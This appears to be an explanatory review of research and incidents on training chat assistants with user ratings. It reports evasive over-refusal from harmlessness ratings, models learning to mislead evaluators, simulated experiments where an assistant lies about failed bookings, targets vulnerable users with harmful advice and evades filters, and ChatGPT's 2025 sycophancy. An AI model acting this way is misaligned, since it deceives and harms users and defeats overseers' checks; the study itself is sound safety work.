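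Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and chat log, and 13 of these combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For one of them, GPT-3.5, the estimate was positive, which he attributes to users who kept retrying the refused request.

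A user who repeats a refused request may produce a complaint signal, while one who leaves may not. Two assistants could therefore annoy their users equally by refusing, but one could have a much higher complaint rate because its users are more likely to repeat the request.

### When raters rewarded evasion

Anthropic had the opposite problem in its early work. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company collected helpfulness and harmlessness ratings separately. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies from the model for the harmlessness ratings, and the label recorded which of two replies was more harmless. An evasive reply to a harmful request is about as harmless as a reply can be, so evasive replies won these comparisons, and the trained assistant often refused to answer controversial questions.

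Bai and colleagues fixed this in *Constitutional AI* by no longer using human labels for harmlessness:

1. They gave harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful. The model criticised its own answer according to a written principle and then rewrote it, sometimes several times. They trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model wrote pairs of replies to harmful requests, and an AI model chose the one that better fitted a principle.
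3. They combined these choices with human ratings of helpfulness to train a reward model, and used it for reinforcement learning.

There were only about ten principles. The goal was an assistant that refuses harmful requests but always engages with the user and explains its objection. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the rewritten reply says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and could get the user into legal trouble. Pasch's results suggest that users would resent this less than a formulaic refusal, though they would probably still prefer to get the help they asked for.

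Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to the ones trained on human labels of harmfulness. But Bai and colleagues had changed the instructions for this comparison, telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive reply if both were equally harmless. They say this is why the older assistant trained for harmlessness didn't have a larger lead in harmlessness scores over the one trained only for helpfulness.

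### Why raters disagree about refusals

Anthropic's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's users were answering different questions, and they wanted different things from the model.

| | Anthropic's early harmlessness ratings | Chatbot Arena | Thumbs-down button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the rater | Which reply is more harmless? | Which reply is better? | None |
| Does the rater want the answer? | Usually not | Usually | Usually |
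| Is a non-answer a failure? | No | Yes | The user decides |

A crowdworker who asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi is doing a job and loses nothing if the model refuses, whereas a refusal denies a Chatbot Arena user the joke they asked for. Thumbs-down ratings are more like Chatbot Arena votes, so training on them should usually make an assistant less inclined to refuse. Flags and reports are more like the harmlessness ratings. Hardly anyone would report a refusal as dangerous, so training a model to draw fewer reports could produce an evasive assistant again.

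Changing the question also changes how reward models score replies. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of the Claude 2 reward model without retraining it. They started each conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful replies. Replies selected with this version were consistently less sycophantic than those selected with the ordinary one.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that language models acting as judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users do, but found no such gap for technical refusals. A company that replaces its users' ratings with a model's, perhaps to avoid sycophancy, may therefore end up with an assistant that refuses more often than its users want.

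### Whether the asker should be the rater

Schulman's suspicion, as Lambert quotes it, applied "especially when the user does both", that is, writes the prompt and rates the reply. Crowdworkers wrote the provocative prompts behind the harmlessness ratings, yet the ratings still favoured replies that turned those prompts down. This suggests that writing the prompt may matter less than hoping for a particular answer, which real users do much more often than crowdworkers.

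A clean test would show the same two replies to the person who asked and to a stranger, and compare their choices. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are a rough substitute, because some participants rated advice about their own conflict and others about an imagined one. If a personal stake makes people prefer agreement more, the gap in ratings should be larger for people's own conflicts. It was smaller, at 0.46 points, compared with 0.64 and 0.90 for imagined conflicts.

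That is only slight evidence against Schulman's idea, because the experiments differed in many other ways. The people discussing their own conflicts had a long conversation instead of a single reply, and their conflicts were more ambiguous. The other participants imagined themselves as the poster, so they weren't really strangers. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers were closer to being strangers, and they mostly chose the truth. But they were judging facts, and nobody asked the people who held the misconceptions. Schulman's idea is plausible, but these experiments give it little direct support.

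### Approving more wrong answers

Raters who dislike errors can still approve answers that contain them if they don't notice the errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder to notice. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

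The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary RLHF. For the passage questions, they tried two reward models, a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes and a specialised one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they imitated a hurried human checker by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. They had found that people checking such programs wrote 2.4 simple tests on average.

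35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| | Passages, general reward | Passages, specialised reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
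| Judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The evaluators were also diligent. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The wrong answers became more convincing after training. Before training, a model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which was easy to catch. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more believable. The wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which these programs tended to pass. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's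 program passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the evaluator's first test.

Suppose that each rejection of a wrong answer is a complaint. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the general reward model, evaluators rejected 53.3% of those answers before training and 29.8% after it, so complaints would have fallen by 44% without any errors being fixed. They would have fallen by 41% with the specialised reward model and by 26% for the programs. The third row of the table of imaginary complaints at the start shows the same effect, with the same mistakes becoming harder to notice, but the rejections here came from real people.

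A fall in complaints is therefore weak evidence of fewer errors if the model has been trained on people's reactions. The company would also need to know whether users still catch errors as often as before, which it can learn only by checking some replies independently.

Real users could do better or worse than these evaluators. Someone who runs a program every day may find a bug that a student with ten minutes to check it would miss. But most users aren't paid to spot mistakes, and many don't check at all. The models were also small by today's standards, and Wen and colleagues tested only two kinds of task. Kongsilp's 2026 experiment, in which simulated customers thanked an agent for tasks it had failed, suggests that the problem isn't limited to their setup.

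Wen and colleagues also used the same reinforcement learning method to train models that were rewarded for matching the true answers instead of for seeming right. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often.

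## Experiments with simulated users who rate the replies

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged answers from before and after training, but their verdicts were never used to train the model. A company that trains on thumbs ratings repeatedly releases a model, collects ratings and retrains it. Testing this process on real people would be slow and expensive, and unethical if the model might start giving dangerous advice. Williams and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the users.

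The experiments tested for feedback gaming, a kind of reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising the training score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose. In feedback gaming, the model does this by influencing or deceiving the person who gives the rating.

### How the loop works

1. The assistant talks with thousands of simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 opening situations, and no run used the same one twice.
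2. A language model puts itself in the user's place and rates the assistant's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings get a thumbs-up, the sixteenth with the lowest get a thumbs-down, and the rest drop out.
4. The assistant trains on these labels with KTO, and the updated assistant starts the next round.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They then tested the version with the highest ratings, which is probably the one a company would release. They used cut-offs because the models simulating users were very bad at giving thumbs ratings only occasionally when told to.

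Real feedback is much sparser than in these experiments, where one conversation in eight gets a label. Hong and colleagues counted about one dislike per 600 sessions. A sixteenth of the simulated conversations also get a thumbs-down regardless of quality. The speed of the changes is therefore weak evidence of how fast a real product would change.

In most experiments, the assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. The same model played most of the users. The experiments used four settings.

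| Setting | What the user brings | What earns a high rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Approval of the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | No bad news | To hide that the booking had failed |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky for the first time | A later good experience, if the user tries it | To leave out the risks |
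| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The assistant rarely wrote anything harmful at first, so KTO had few harmful replies to reinforce. Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

### The booking that always fails

In one booking conversation, a user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* for his parents' anniversary. The assistant sends a command to the booking software, which returns a database error. The user sees only the chat, so he doesn't know about the error until the assistant tells him.

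Williams and colleagues set up the software to fail every time. They tell the assistant that its main goal is to give the user a great experience, and that users can't see error messages. Their instructions for the model that rates the replies include the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." An honest reply therefore tends to get a low rating, like the honest reply to the flu patient.

The assistant learned three ways around this:

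- It claimed that the booking had gone through.
- It tried to talk the user out of booking, for example by asking whether he really wanted to visit New York in this weather.
- It carried on as if it had never tried to book, and asked for more details.

The false confirmation is plain deception. Asking for unnecessary details is evasive because it delays telling the user whether he has a ticket. It contains no false statement, but it leaves him with a false impression. Talking the user out of the trip falls between the two. Like an evasive reply, it avoids addressing the failed booking, but it also changes what the user wants so that he no longer minds having no ticket.

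These replies would produce different complaints later. Someone who was given a false confirmation will find out at the theatre, probably long after rating the conversation. Someone who decided against the trip may never find out, and could easily think the decision was his own.

How often the assistant lied rather than evaded also depended on small details. When the researchers had it write private notes before each reply, the trained version stopped making up bookings but still didn't mention the error. In one set of notes, it reasoned that mentioning the error "is not helpful".

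A booking service that always fails is unrealistic, and this affects the result because the assistant could never earn a good rating by booking a ticket. A real service would usually succeed, but the ratings after each failure would still favour hiding it, and a service with a million bookings and a 1% failure rate would have 10,000 failures to learn from. The hint that users can't see errors is also artificial. It probably sped up the learning, though the ratings alone would reward an assistant that happened to try hiding failures without the hint.

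The experiment doesn't need unusual users, however. A user is "gameable" if a harmful or deceptive reply can get a good rating from them. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll explains that everyone is gameable in the booking setting because nobody can see whether the software worked. The only other assumption is that people dislike bad news.

### Targeting 2% of users

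The therapy setting needs a stronger assumption, since many people with a gambling problem would be appalled by a therapist who encouraged it. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users into two groups. Gameable users gave high ratings when the assistant approved of their habit, and the others did so when it told them to stop. The assistant also received notes on each user, as a chatbot with a memory might, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

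When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and continued to give the other 98% appropriate advice. It treated gameable users about as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share. In a version with 10% gameable users, the researchers tested the trained assistant on two copies of the same simulated man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. It told the copy with dependent traits to take a small hit, but congratulated the other on staying clean and suggested exercise or meditation.

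Describing someone as gullible makes the assistant's job rather easy, so the researchers also tried other cues, with half of the users gameable.

| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear signs in their first message, no notes | The assistant learned to target them faster than with notes |
| Faint signs in their first message, no notes | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
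| Nothing at first, only their later replies | It gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others |
| A liking for red instead of blue | It learned to target them faster than with the "gullible" notes |

The colour result suggests that the assistant can rely on a harmless detail that predicts the rating, without understanding vulnerability. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" slowed the learning, because the safety-trained model was more careful with users described that way.

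But these tests are weaker evidence about a 2% minority than they seem. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of all users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them is enough. When 2% are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. Written character traits can easily meet that standard, but a faint cue in a single message might not. So the study shows that a model can target a tiny minority when the cue is clear, but not how well it would do with the cues in ordinary messages.

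Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share of the data. A model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If that is right, a very popular assistant would be more exposed than a small one with the same mix of users, because 2% of its ratings would be many more examples. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that even a single user's votes can change a feedback-trained model's behaviour for everyone.

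### Why averages and standard tests miss it

If the assistant gives harmful advice to every gameable user and to nobody else, 98% of its conversations are fine. Someone who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The complaint rate would not reveal the harm, because the users who get the harmful advice like it. An A/B test would show the new version doing better.

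The researchers ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues on their trained models. One checks whether a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The other checks whether the model is more positive about a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user says they like it or wrote it. They also ran a toxicity test, in which the model completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each.

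Sycophancy scores hardly changed for most models. They rose a little after training on political questions and after therapy training in which every user was gameable, but when 2% of users were gameable, the model scored the same as the original. The model trained to give risky advice became less sycophantic on the tests as its advice got worse.

The harmful behaviour spread beyond the exact situations in training. The assistant trained on risky advice, for example, also lied about failed bookings. The test questions probably missed the behaviour because they don't contain anything that marks the user as gameable. In a discussion under their post about the study, one of the researchers guessed that adding the character traits of gameable users to the questions would produce much worse scores. They also thought that a company could afford to run such tests regularly with each user's stored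 memory, and that this would catch some of the harmful behaviour but probably not all of it.

The assistant's private notes weren't a reliable warning either. In the therapy setting, the assistant nearly always described the harmful advice there as good for the user and rarely mentioned exploiting anyone. In one deliberately extreme test, the background information included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this user. Only one of 20 replies advised him against it. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but warn that written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply.

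### Safety data and filters

The first remedy Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. They used two public collections of replies that people had compared for harmlessness, one of them from Anthropic. Even when this material made up 75% of the training data, it reduced harmful behaviour only slightly. In the therapy setting, however, it made the model score much better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

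The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully before training. The researchers tried filtering with a short instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale that excluded any conversation scoring above 2. In another version, they used the removed conversations as examples of bad behaviour. Filtering often helped somewhat, but no version was clearly best, and combining versions did not add their benefits together.

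The filter failed for two reasons. In the therapy and political settings, it was good at spotting harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned from the conversations the filter passed. Some acceptable replies were slightly more indulgent than others and got better ratings. After enough rounds of training that favoured these replies, the assistant was writing replies far worse than any it had trained on. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation.

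A company can't make user ratings safer by deleting the worst examples if users still rate the same behavior highly in the remaining replies.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to detect the problem. With bookings, this happened even though the filter had access to the failed commands and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. The filter did stop the false confirmations, but the assistant then began talking users out of their plans. In an example from Carroll's talk, a user wants tickets for an international film festival. The assistant warns that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first.

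Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because each fix leads to a subtler version of the same behaviour. The flu example had a similar result on paper, where a penalty for agreeing with the user turned most replies into deflections. In both cases, the fix blocked one way of avoiding a bad rating, but honest replies still got bad ratings.

None of these remedies rewarded the assistant for admitting that the booking had failed. That would have been easy to try, because the booking software records whether each command worked, and a program could compare the reply with that record. A penalty for any reply that hid a failure would apply to the lie, the steering and the unneeded question. Therapy has no such record, so a developer would need a trustworthy judge of the advice, and the filter's performance suggests that a small language model isn't good enough.

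After the talk, someone asked Carroll whether a company could train a model to recognise gameable users and exclude their ratings. He thought the idea might have some merit, since the assistant's own notes sometimes identified the traits that made a user vulnerable. This would not solve the booking problem, because the company would have to exclude every user's ratings in that case.

### Simulated users, gameable ratings and small models

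The most serious objection is that the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward. In the overspending version of the therapy setting, for example, the instructions for rating on behalf of a gameable user state that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". Such an experiment can show what a model learns from these ratings, but not that real people give them.

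Williams and colleagues argue that harmful behaviour can emerge even if only a few people reward it. They expect ratings to be imperfect because people like validation, rate before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything the assistant does, and because some may deliberately reward bad behaviour. They concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, especially the advice setting, where taking a harmful risk always leads to a good experience.

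How well the simulated ratings represent real ones depends on the setting. They are convincing for bookings, where the experiment assumes only that people dislike errors and can't see them. They are plausible for therapy, since Claude users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values, so real users do give ratings of this general kind. But agreeing with someone's account of a quarrel is much milder than helping a pharmacist steal medication to pay for lottery tickets, as the trained assistant did. The advice results are weak evidence about real users, because nobody knows how many would reward that kind of help or whether they would bother to rate it.

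The assistant also trained almost entirely on ratings, whereas OpenAI, for example, combines them with scores for correctness and safety. The experiments with added safety data are closer to normal practice and suggest that a second source of training doesn't automatically fix problems caused by the first. The flu assistant needed a reward for correct or honest answers in the same conversations, which these experiments don't test.

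The researchers repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and found a similar rise in harmful behaviour with little adjustment to the method. This makes a quirk of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such as weak safety training, an unlikely explanation. But even the largest Gemma-2 model is small, and these models date from 2024. A stronger model might be more resistant to bad ratings, or it might be better at working out what each user will reward, and the study doesn't show which effect would be larger. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce much more harm than training on short ones.

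Williams and colleagues address the lack of real people in their experiments by pointing to Wen and colleagues' results with human evaluators. They argue that gaming hired evaluators should be harder than gaming users, because the model has no information about the individual evaluator. This argument is reasonable for targeting individuals but less convincing for hidden errors, which users are sometimes better able to notice than evaluators.

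The paper also notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. It says this training could have produced one company's replies, which resembled those in the experiments. This is a reason to investigate those platforms, but it is not evidence that the training was the cause.

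### Later experiments, some with real people

A simulated shop provides better evidence about real people. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to help customers choose between three products. The assistant could see each product's features but the customer couldn't, so a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution had to ask. In the first version, simulated customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation. As training went on, their satisfaction rose while the value they got from their purchases fell. In a second version, the customers learned whether the product met their needs before rating the assistant.

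The researchers then had 200 real people shop with one of the two assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings right after the chat were almost the same, so a thumbs-down button at that point would not have told these assistants apart. The participants weren't buying anything for themselves, and they chose from a short list of questions with pre-written answers. Even so, the result is good evidence that deception learned from simulated customers also works on people, at least when they can't check what the assistant tells them.

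In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what the models trained on immediate satisfaction told customers. They varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest product and measured how often it claimed the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
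| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training on satisfaction made this assistant less evasive because customers preferred a confident yes. When the information was missing, the share of replies that left the question open fell from 62% to 10%. The booking assistant sometimes became evasive to hide bad news, because a filter was catching its lies. Which habit a model learns seems to depend on which one the rater or filter accepts.

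The researchers also asked the model about the features in separate multiple-choice questions, and used the probabilities it gave each answer to estimate what it had understood from the product information. Its grasp of the facts had declined much less than its honesty with customers. This is mildly encouraging, because a developer who changed the reward would not have to teach the model the facts again.

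Other experiments have found much smaller effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. They measured five kinds of bad behaviour, such as misrepresenting a product, and found an increase in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. The largest relative increase was in made-up claims in one model's social media posts, which rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Made-up claims became less common in the other model's posts.

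El and Zou also asked real people to choose between sales pitches from before and after training. Participants picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which shows that simulated preferences can carry over to humans. Misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so the result isn't evidence that people were rewarding deception, and most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better writing.

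The results probably differ from the booking experiment's mainly because an honest reply could still succeed. A truthful sales pitch can win, and a model can make it more appealing without lying, but a truthful message about a failed booking gets a low rating however well the assistant writes it. El and Zou also trained their models in a single pass, without the repeated rounds that made Williams and colleagues' assistant more extreme. None of these later experiments trained an assistant with more than 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how a much larger model would respond to the same ratings.

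## Chat assistants in use: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Meta AI

The experiments with simulated users involved small models and mostly invented ratings. Two companies have described the results of training large assistants on real users' reactions. OpenAI published its account after a failure and included few measurements. Meta ran a controlled comparison on millions of prompts, but it trained on heart reactions, which signal pleasure, rather than on complaints.

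### The update of 25 April

In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and by default they talked to GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing a new version of that model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI says that by Sunday it could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

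The new version would praise almost anything. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

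OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Its engineers had built many candidate versions, picked the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day when using it. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise.

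The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, even though its Model Spec tells models not to be sycophantic, so nobody could measure how sycophantic the model was. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between good scores and a few people's impressions, and it chose the scores, which it now calls the wrong decision.

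OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates as well as large ones. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings, though it had said in its first statement that it was changing how it used feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

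### How much the thumbs ratings explain

OpenAI says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. It is less certain why the model became sycophantic, and calls its explanation an "early assessment". It says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift.

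Changes that are safe separately can do this in combination. Suppose the main reward scores a correct but unwelcome reply 0.03 higher than an agreeable falsehood, while the thumbs reward scores the falsehood 0.05 higher. (These numbers are invented.)

| Training | Lead of the correct reply |
|---|---|
| Main reward only | +0.030 |
| Thumbs reward gets 30% of the weight | 0.7 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.05 = +0.006 |
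| Another change halves the main reward's preference for the correct reply | +0.015 |
| Both changes | 0.7 × 0.015 − 0.3 × 0.05 = −0.0045 |

A company that tested the two changes separately would approve both, and the combined model would learn to prefer the falsehood. OpenAI's explanation is therefore coherent, but it may still be wrong. The usual check is an ablation, which means training the model again with one of the changes left out, and OpenAI has published none. The statement that each change looked beneficial alone is also weak evidence, since OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and could easily have missed a small increase from any of them.

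Employees gave the Times a firmer answer, saying that several teams had examined how HH was made and concluded that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Their account supports the idea that the ratings were a major cause, but it includes no figures.

There is also good reason to think the new thumbs reward wasn't the only cause, because the model OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. That version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI kept it because an older one would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality too sycophantic.

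Users' preferences had probably been shaping GPT-4o well before April. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe how OpenAI's shift towards relying on user feedback helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic. In passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, the Journal's sources say that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. OpenAI's internal name for the method was LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Versions trained heavily this way before the first release were not much better at science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using these preference signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

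If this is right, the April reward added to existing pressure toward sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

### Why users complained about a model they had preferred

Users in the A/B test liked HH, but complaints began as soon as OpenAI released it to everyone. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, highlighted a Reddit post whose author said ChatGPT had called his "shit on a stick" business idea genius and told him to invest $30,000 in it. Journalists were soon looking into the story. OpenAI also had evidence from its own usage data that weekend, but its first statement thanked the people who had spoken up.

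A thumbs rating and a public post measure different things. A user who clicks a thumbs button is judging one reply, usually just after reading it. Praise for your business plan is pleasant and might be deserved, but it looks worthless once you learn that ChatGPT also praises the soggy cereal cafe. You can only learn that by seeing other people's conversations, such as those shared in public posts.

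Public posts also let outsiders object. The flu patient may be glad to hear that antibiotics will help, but a stranger who reads the same reply online doesn't share that hope and may know that they don't work against flu. The equivalent in the Los Angeles police study would be giving victims as much say as suspects.

When a company adds up clicks, a slight preference among most users can outweigh strong objections from the rest. But a single absurd example posted on Reddit can be enough to make somebody at the company look into it. Many of the best examples came from users who were deliberately testing the assistant with ideas they already knew were terrible.

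Public complaints worked quickly here because the flattery was blatant and funny. They did much less about GG, whose milder flattery remained the default. The first hint of trouble came in March as praise, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Such people are unlikely to click thumbs-down or post a complaint.

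Public pressure can also favour warmth over accuracy. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. By October, Altman was promising to make ChatGPT friendlier again.

### Blaming the signal or the testing

Some critics thought OpenAI should not have used the ratings at all. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, said that training on thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, opposed using any reward signal from users. He argued that a model that learns to cheat on user ratings learns to manipulate people, whereas cheating on maths problems only produces some faulty answers.

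Shear is right that a reward based on ratings depends on what the user thinks, but automatic tests aren't as safe as he suggests. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model when its programs passed two simple tests, with no human judging them, and its wrong programs became harder for people to catch.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would allow companies to use thumbs ratings to assess a model but not to train it. He also wanted hands-on testers to have a veto. He complained that OpenAI only tests for problems it already has in mind. The veto would have stopped HH, but keeping ratings out of training might not have, because choosing the version users like best also optimises for their approval. Mowshowitz accepts this, and expects A/B tests to favour sycophancy too.

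Lambert was more sympathetic to OpenAI. He thought ChatGPT's flattery came from an ordinary mistake in training and testing, though many well-respected people he knew in AI believed that OpenAI had done it on purpose and backed down only because of the reaction. OpenAI checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, nearly all of them looked good, and researchers are trained to trust measurements over hunches. Lambert's technical explanation was that reinforcement learning improves whichever reward is easiest to improve, and that a reward based on predicting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably too easy.

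Lambert also said that the people who train the behaviour of AI models weren't thinking about keeping users. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported in the Times that the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and that HH did well on it. Both accounts could be true, since Lambert was talking about researchers and the Times mostly about the product team. If one group trains on ratings and another picks the version that brings people back, a model can become sycophantic without anybody intending it.

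Lambert suspects that thumbs-ups do more harm than thumbs-downs. He says people click thumbs-down in frustration, but he has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. If he is right, that would favor complaint-based training. But agreeing with a user's mistake tends to prevent a thumbs-down as well as earn a thumbs-up, and OpenAI has not published separate results for the two ratings.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said since

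In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had "changed how we use feedback", without giving details, and that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, a test HH would have passed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, is more specific. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. GPT-4o was evidently still quite sycophantic months after the rollback. The improvement is probably real, but if OpenAI used the same kind of automatic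 grader for both training and testing, the model may partly have learned to be sycophantic in ways the grader misses.

OpenAI also gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that it could not complete, for example with a web browser that returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting this. The experiment with the failed bookings did not include this training. In tests with broken browsing tools, GPT-5's reasoning model deceived the user 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3.

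OpenAI continued to use user ratings after this. GPT-5 includes a router, which decides which model answers each message, and OpenAI trains it partly on how often users prefer a response, along with measured correctness. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thinks OpenAI has dealt with the worst effects of such training and can now benefit from it. Someone who worked on GPT-4o told them that the gain in daily users had been "a 'wow' bump".

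Anthropic also lists training on its privacy page as a possible use of thumbs feedback, but the company's researchers have expressed doubts. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that the high ratings for potentially harmful conversations may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences. The ratings might also reflect a lasting wish to defer to an assistant, in which case asking users again a month later wouldn't help much.

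Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a later project that used the feedback button differently, found sycophancy in 9% of personal guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user didn't. An objection can therefore make an assistant more agreeable within a single conversation, before any training on that objection.

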